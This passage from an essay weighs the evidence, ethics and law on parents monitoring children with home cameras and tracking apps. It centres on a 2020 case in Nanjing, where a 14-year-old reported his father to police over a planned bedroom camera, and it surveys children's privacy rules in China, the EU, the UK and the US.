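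Checking could also become a habit that keeps the worry going. A worried parent learns that checking brings relief, so checks again at the next worry and gets less practice at tolerating uncertainty. Lenore Skenazy, who heads Let Grow, told KQED that regular surveillance slows the growth of a "trust muscle" that parents used to develop because they had no choice. The Estonian parents who caught themselves checking several times an hour fit this account.

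The evidence doesn't show that monitoring raises parents' anxiety instead of easing it. Most parents who track say that it helps. Among Dutch parents, tracking was weakly linked to disliking uncertainty, but those who track may have disliked uncertainty before they started. In the smaller 2019 sample, more anxious parents also checked school results more often, but the 2024 survey didn't confirm this. The Mott figures may overstate the benefits of tracking, because parents it made miserable could have stopped and would then not be counted.

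Tracking could relieve parents' worry in the moment and still make them worry more later. A survey that asks parents how tracking makes them feel in general can't detect that pattern.

### What a better study would measure

Researchers could settle some of this with longitudinal studies that follow the same families for several years, starting before they install a camera. They would test whether a parent who checked more than usual one month was more anxious, or heard less from the child, the next. Comparing a family with itself rules out the effects of differences that don't change, such as a strict upbringing or a dangerous street. Other changes in the same month could still confuse the results, as when a new boyfriend leads to both more checking and less talking.

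Researchers would also need a record of what parents do, because people are poor at remembering how often they pick up a phone. Pelham Lab's *Tracking Teens' Location Study* is testing a way to use screenshots to record the time parents spend on tracking apps. Camera apps could provide a similar record of when a parent opened the live video or an old clip, if the family agreed to share it.

A randomised trial would be better still. It would take families who were already thinking of buying a camera and randomly assign them to get one now or wait a year. The two groups should then be alike except for the camera, so any difference between them would be due to the camera or to chance. The table shows roughly how many families each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference at the usual 5% significance level. The injury rates are hypothetical.

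| Outcome | What to measure | Families per group | Difference to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common injuries | Treatment in medical records over a year | 3,200 | From 10% of children to 8% |
| Rare, serious harm | The same records | 47,000 | From 1 child in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Speed of help | Minutes until an adult responds to a staged alarm | 25 | Large (0.8 standard deviations) |
| Parent's anxiety | Short ratings several times a day, before and after checking | 390 | Small (0.2 standard deviations) |
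| Child's trust and disclosure | Questions the child answers in private, repeated for years | 390 | Small (0.2 standard deviations) |

A study of a few hundred families would be enough to learn whether a camera makes parents calmer or children more secretive, and a few dozen families would be enough to test whether it brings help sooner in a drill. A study would need tens of thousands of families to show that a camera prevents serious harm, which is probably why nobody has done one.

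Researchers should also group the children by age. If a camera helped with seven-year-olds but harmed trust at 15, an average over both ages could show no effect. Teenagers would have to agree to the study as well as their parents, and those who object most to cameras would refuse. A trial of removing cameras might include more of them. Families who already have a camera would be randomly assigned to switch it off for three months or leave it on, so a 15-year-old who hates the camera would have a good reason to take part.

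## Is a parent entitled to watch a child at home?

A trial could measure how a camera affects 15-year-olds on average, but it could not settle whether a parent may install one when the child objects. A parent can wrong a child by using a camera even if it does no measurable harm, and may be right to use one that does some harm if the danger is serious enough. Arguments about this make little progress when one person is picturing a toddler near the stairs and another a teenager in bed, so it helps to test every argument on the same case.

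### A bedroom in Nanjing

In late summer 2020, a 14-year-old boy in Nanjing, in eastern China, reported his father to the police. According to Sixth Tone's *Home Surveillance Raises Questions About Chinese Parenting Habits*, the father had said he would put a surveillance camera in the boy's room. He explained that he wasn't home often, that his son was obsessed with video games, and that he had hoped to supervise the boy's studies. In a video report he asks, "How much privacy do you have?" and then, "Who am I? Why can't I monitor you?" Zhang (2020) writes in *Monitoring teens no way to check addictions* that the police tried to mediate.

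Sixth Tone describes a father's plan to install the camera, but Zhang writes that he had already installed it. The editor's introduction to *Where Parental Obligation Ends and a Child’s Right to Privacy Begins*, an opinion piece by a Shanghai lawyer, Si (2020), agrees with Zhang. None of the three accounts includes the outcome of the dispute. The planned camera is the better test case, because the father could still have changed his mind.

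In the boy's favour, he is 14, the camera is in his bedroom, he objects to it, and nobody mentions a physical danger. In the father's favour, he was open about the camera and had a real problem to deal with while he was away. Other Chinese parents have used cameras for the same purpose. Sixth Tone mentions an 11-year-old whose mother put one on his bookshelf to watch him study, and Yan's *‘Control freaks’* describes parents who kept one in their son's bedroom for six years and took it down after his university entrance exam.

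### The duty to protect

John Locke argued in the *Two Treatises of Government* that parents have power over their children because they have a duty to look after them until the children can look after themselves. This is still a very good defence of parental authority. A father who has a duty to keep his two-year-old out of the pond must be allowed to watch her.

Other people also hold parents to this duty. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* mentions American mothers who were charged with child endangerment for leaving children in a car or a park while they ran errands or went to a job interview. It also mentions parents who were held responsible for a child's illegal downloads. A parent who will be blamed has a fair claim to know what is going on.

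But authority that comes from a duty extends only as far as the duty requires. Rooney (2010), in *Trusting children*, suggests monitoring an individual child only when there is a significant risk, the adults have already tried teaching and negotiation, and there is evidence that monitoring might reduce the risk. Si applies a similar proportionality test and concludes that the Nanjing father's camera was "an abuse of guardianship".

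The father does badly on this test. Too much gaming is a reasonable worry, but it isn't an emergency, and a camera would only let him watch his son play from somewhere else. He could have set a time limit on the console or asked a relative to look in. His best answer is that limits need an adult at home to enforce them, and that he was away because he had to earn a living. That is a good reason for a video call at homework time, but not for a camera that also records the boy sleeping and getting dressed.

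If the boy had talked about killing himself, many people who reject this camera would accept close watching for a while, although they would probably want someone in the house to do it.

### Whose house, and whose child

The landlord in the workbook study who said that "the house is my domain" was relying on ownership, which is a weak basis for watching anybody. If owning a building gave someone the right to film a child in it, parents who rent would have less authority over their children than parents who own their homes, and their landlord would have more than they do. Owning a house gives someone the right to alter the building, but it doesn't settle what they may learn about the people who live there, especially people who can't move out.

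A more sensible version of the argument is that somebody has to run the household, and parents pay for it and are responsible for what happens in it. This supports a parent's right to install a doorbell camera even if a teenager dislikes it. The argument is weaker for cameras further inside the house and weakest for the bedroom, because little of the work of running a household happens there.

Being entitled to watch a child doesn't excuse a parent from asking what the child thinks. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* cites research in which the people who chose the smart devices for a home often hadn't consulted the others, because "they did not consider them equal decision-makers in the home." A 14-year-old isn't an equal decision-maker, but a parent can still consult him and change the plan in response.

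When the Nanjing father asked "Who am I?", he was claiming that being a father entitled him to watch his son. He didn't mention the house. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman made a more careful argument of this kind in 1980. He held that parents and children have an intimate relationship that needs freedom from outside interference, and that talk of rights suits strangers better than families. He has a point, since a family that settled every quarrel by citing rights would be a cold place to grow up.

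Schoeman was mainly defending the family against the state, though, and a father's right to keep officials out doesn't establish what he may do to his son. If the father's authority comes from their intimacy, he has a strong reason not to damage it. If his son would rather talk to the police than to him, that suggests he has already damaged it.

### What a 14-year-old can't yet judge

Parents override children's choices partly because children make some decisions badly. Adults accept rules about bedtime, vegetables and seat belts for a child that they would resent for themselves. Gaming supports the father's case because many 14-year-olds, like many adults, mean to stop at ten and are still playing at midnight.

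If a boy can't switch off a game, that is a reason to limit his gaming. He may still be able to judge that he doesn't want anyone watching him undress. A camera covers everything in its view, including things he is competent to decide for himself.

Children also become more competent as they grow, so a justification that depends on their lack of competence gets weaker every year. Si considers a fixed age, such as 14, from which the law would trust young people to make their own judgments, but admits that choosing the age is hard. Courts like fixed ages because they are simple to apply. Parents know their own children and can do better by agreeing what would have to change for the camera to come down. The parents in Yan's article seem to have decided by the exam timetable, which has nothing to do with what their son could manage at 13 or at 17.

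Acting for a child's own good also requires that the child benefit, which well-meaning parents can miss. A mother who checks the camera to calm herself or to save a phone call may be acting reasonably, but she can't defend it by pointing to the child's immaturity.

### A claim the child has now

Philosophical arguments for a child's privacy from parents tend to combine a claim about the person the child already is with a claim about the adult the child will become. The two should be assessed separately because only the second depends on evidence about development.

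A 14-year-old boy already has friendships, moods, a changing body and opinions he is still forming. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that people need some control over who knows what about them so that they can have different kinds of relationships with different people. The boy might tell a friend about a crush and tell his mother that he is scared of failing maths. A bedroom camera with a microphone would reveal both to his father. The boy could then no longer confide either to his father, who would already know.

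This also answers part of Schoeman's worry about families and rights. If closeness depends on choosing to tell each other things, some privacy inside the family helps make it close.

The friend has a claim too. Whatever parental authority the father has over his son doesn't extend to a classmate who visits and talks in the same room.

Parents can fairly reply that they already know far more about a child than any stranger does, since they wash the sheets, talk to the doctor and read the school reports. A child has less privacy than an adult but still has a claim to some, even if that claim isn't absolute. A credible threat to the child's life would outweigh it, but a disappointing school report wouldn't justify filming the child's bedroom. In practice, the parent has to give a reason for watching, without requiring the child to explain why he wants to be left alone.

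A baby's claim to privacy from a parent is very weak. A six-month-old doesn't mind being seen and needs to be watched. The baby may still have some claim, since the parent could post the footage and the child could mind a great deal at 13.

### Room to become independent

Constant monitoring can also make it harder for children to learn to run their own lives. They learn by making mistakes, and a parent who sees every mistake will correct many of them too early. Rooney gives the example of a child who stays out of the swimming pool area because the CCTV would set off an alarm. The child is safe, but nobody knows whether she understands the danger or would stay away from a pool without an alarm. Similarly, a boy who studies because his father is watching may not have learned to study on his own.

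*Children's critical evaluation of parental mediation*, based on interviews about the internet in nine countries, found that as children mature, they can develop a sense of how much independence, trust and personal space they should have, and that this can affect how they judge their parents' monitoring. The Nanjing boy's objection may therefore have been quite normal for his age, even if calling the police was unusual.

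Unlike the argument from present privacy, this one predicts that watched children will turn out less capable. The evidence on home cameras is too thin to confirm that. If a good study found no such effect, this argument would fail, but the boy's objection to being filmed in bed would still hold.

Monitoring can also give a child more independence. The location watch did this for the autistic boy in China, and Rooney accepts that some parents let their children go out only if they can track them. This argument hardly applies to a camera in a boy's own bedroom, since he would be there anyway. The exception would be if the alternative to the camera were something he would like even less, such as boarding school.

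### Trust that nobody checks

Rooney separates two things people mean by trusting a child. The first, borrowed from the philosopher Annette Baier, is relying on someone's goodwill and so being open to harm from them. A father trusts his son in this way when he leaves him alone with the family savings. The second is expressing confidence in a child for the child's own benefit, as in "I trust you to climb that tree safely." The adult may not be sure the child can do it, but being trusted gives the child a reason to try, and succeeding gives them some confidence.

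If a father watches his son do his homework every evening, neither of them learns whether the boy would have done it unwatched. The boy can't prove himself trustworthy because he never has a chance to let his father down. Rooney concludes that surveillance greatly reduces the opportunity to build trust, however gently the adults use it.

The natural objection is that the father had already tried trusting his child, and the child played video games. Trust isn't good in itself if the person being trusted can't live up to it, and Rooney agrees that both children and adults need to use judgment when trusting others. Banks audit even honest cashiers, most of whom aren't offended.

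But a parent, unlike a bank with its cashiers, has to raise the child to become an adult. Parents can also choose which risks to take, and homework is a good place to start because failure does little harm. If the boy wastes a fortnight of evenings, he gets poor marks and an argument. The father could offer him those two weeks without any checks in his bedroom, then look at the homework and limit the console if it isn't done. A parent whose child has already nearly drowned can't take the same approach at the pond.

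Rooney argues that covert monitoring damages trust far more than open monitoring, because the child learns that they were deceived as well as watched. The Nanjing father behaved better in this respect than he might have, since his son knew about the monitoring beforehand and had the chance to object.

### What an ethics of care adds

Most of these arguments weigh one person's claims against another's. Philosophers who write about the ethics of care start instead with the relationship between people who depend on each other. Nel Noddings argued in *Caring* (1984) that caring isn't complete until the other person receives it as care. Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), distinguished caring about somebody from looking after them well, and held that a carer has to pay attention to how the other person responds.

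The Nanjing father may well have cared about his son, but on Tronto's account that would be only the first step, and how the boy responded also matters. The 14-year-old objected clearly by calling the police, and his father answered by asking how much privacy the boy had. Dismissing his son's objection was the father's worst mistake, and it would have been a mistake even if his plan had been a good one.

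One Chinese mother turned off the camera because her autistic son objected to it. Lena, a Belgian teenager, looks after her father by leaving her location sharing on, since he can't sleep unless he can see where she is. A list of rights and duties would probably leave out this kind of care, because she doesn't owe it to him.

A parent has to treat a child's response to being watched as evidence, not as a veto. A toddler who screams in the car seat still has to sit in it. Silence doesn't mean approval, as the nannies who didn't dare ask about cameras showed, so the parent also has to look for other signs, such as whether the child's friends have stopped coming round.

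Boter (2024) goes further in the philosophy thesis *Tracking Norms and Values*, arguing that apps such as Life360 can't be tools of care because their inherent values are opposed to care. That seems too strong, because it doesn't fit Amber, the Belgian pupil who suggested sharing her own location, or the parents Dungey interviewed in Munich.

A weaker version is more convincing. In *Technologies of the self and other* (2019), the philosophers Katleen Gabriels and Mark Coeckelbergh argue that turning a person into data changes how others see them, which in turn changes how they see themselves. Siibak quotes Gabriels on devices that promise parents "virtual togetherness" with a child who is somewhere else. The father's camera would have recorded the hours his son spent gaming. After a month, he might have known a lot about the gaming and little else about his son, and the boy might have started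 to think of himself as the problem his father was monitoring.

A nightly video call also lets a father see his son from far away, but the boy can reply and has some say in what his father sees.

Monitoring a child with an app also involves the company that makes it. A bioethicist writing in The Conversation's *Why parents should think twice about tracking apps for their kids* objects that companies design these apps mainly to earn money from data.

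### What the law requires, and of whom

A parent can have a moral duty that no court should enforce. Police and judges are poorly suited to settling family disputes about privacy at home, and Si warns that outside intervention can further damage the relationship between parent and child, so outsiders should mainly use persuasion. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* adds that judges and legislators tend to protect the family from the state more than they protect its members from each other. It finds that the law offers "virtually no remedy" for monitoring that falls short of abuse.

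The rules people cite most often are mainly aimed at governments and companies.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it means for a parent's bedroom camera |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, Article 16 | States that have ratified it | The state should protect the child's privacy, but the parent isn't a party to the treaty |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Companies, and individuals outside purely personal or household activity | The company has duties, while the parent is usually exempt |
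| UK Children's Code | Online services that children are likely to use | A service within its scope should show children when a parent is monitoring them |
| US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Companies, for children under 13 | No duty on the parent |
| China's law on the protection of minors | Parents, as well as schools, companies and the state | The parent should hear the child's opinion and respect the child's privacy |

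Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has never ratified, protects children against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy. In March 2021, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child explained in General Comment 25 how the Convention applies to digital technology. General comments are influential guidance for governments, but they aren't binding in the way the treaty is. 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of General comment No. 25* reports real progress by 2026 and calls on leaders to hold technology companies to account.

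The committee says that digital surveillance of children shouldn't be routine, indiscriminate or carried out without the child's knowledge, and that people should always consider the least intrusive method. A camera running day and night over a teenager's bed probably wouldn't meet that standard. But the right to object that the committee describes applies to commercial, educational and care settings. For parents, it says that monitoring of a child's "digital activity" should be proportionate and suit the child's growing abilities. A boy asleep in bed isn't engaged in digital activity, so the document's wording supports him a little less than its general aims do.

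European data protection law has an exemption for purely personal or household activity, which normally covers a parent filming inside the home. It doesn't cover the company that processes the video. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man whose home camera also filmed the street couldn't rely on the exemption. UK law has a similar exemption, and the online complaint form of the country's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, includes an early question about whether the camera records anything outside the owner's property (ICO's *Complaints about home CCTV systems*). The law can therefore restrict a camera that films a neighbour's driveway more than one that films only a child's bedroom.

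The UK Children's Code is the rule closest to what the teenagers in earlier studies asked for. If a service lets a parent monitor a child's online activity or location, the ICO's *Geolocation tracking* recommends that it show the child an obvious sign during monitoring, such as a lit icon. The service should also give parents information about the child's right to privacy. These duties fall on the service, so a parent who ignores the information does not breach the code. The code covers services that children are likely to use themselves, so it fits a phone app better than a camera that only the father can access. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a related duty on services to protect children.

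In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission amended its children's online privacy rule, COPPA, in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now counts face templates and voiceprints as personal information and bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. It lets parents control what companies collect about their children, but it gives children no control over what their parents collect. It covers only children under 13.

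American wiretap law can apply to a parent, because a camera's microphone may record a conversation the parent isn't part of. Federal law generally requires the consent of at least one person in the conversation. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court accepted that a parent can consent on the child's behalf if the parent reasonably and in good faith believes that recording is necessary for the child's best interests. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* points out that, with this kind of authority, the person who consents for the child can also be the one invading the child's privacy.

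China's law addresses parents much more directly. The version in force at the time of the Nanjing dispute already required parents to inform a child about decisions affecting the child's rights and interests and to listen to their opinion, according to AppInChina's translation. About six weeks after the story broke, the legislature adopted a revision, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Protection of Minors* (2020), which took effect in June 2021. It lists protecting minors' privacy among the requirements for handling matters that concern them and directs parents to consider a child's "true will". AppInChina's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on the Protection of Minors* (2024) shows that a later amendment kept the privacy requirement.

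The father could cite the same law in reply. Under it, parents must not let children indulge in the internet and should stop bad behaviour with reasonable discipline. But when parents can't fully perform their duties because they work away, the law requires a capable adult to look after the child, and a camera does not meet that requirement.

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, also gives everyone a right to privacy that no organisation or individual may violate by prying or intruding. Liu, Li and Zhang (2024) report that a court in Xuzhou relied on the Code when it ordered a man to take down two cameras that recorded his neighbours coming and going. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, China's data law requires companies to get a parent's consent to handle the data of children under 14. The boy in Nanjing had just passed that age, so a company wouldn't have needed his father's permission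 under that rule.

The 14-year-old in Nanjing would still have found it hard to use any of these rights against his father. Si points out that a minor in China can't bring a civil case without a guardian, and the boy's guardian was the father he had reported. NDTV reported that a 20-year-old student who had already left home went to the police in Beijing over a camera in her bedroom, and her parents agreed to take it down. The police had no obvious power to order that in either city, but the boy had to go home with his father afterwards.
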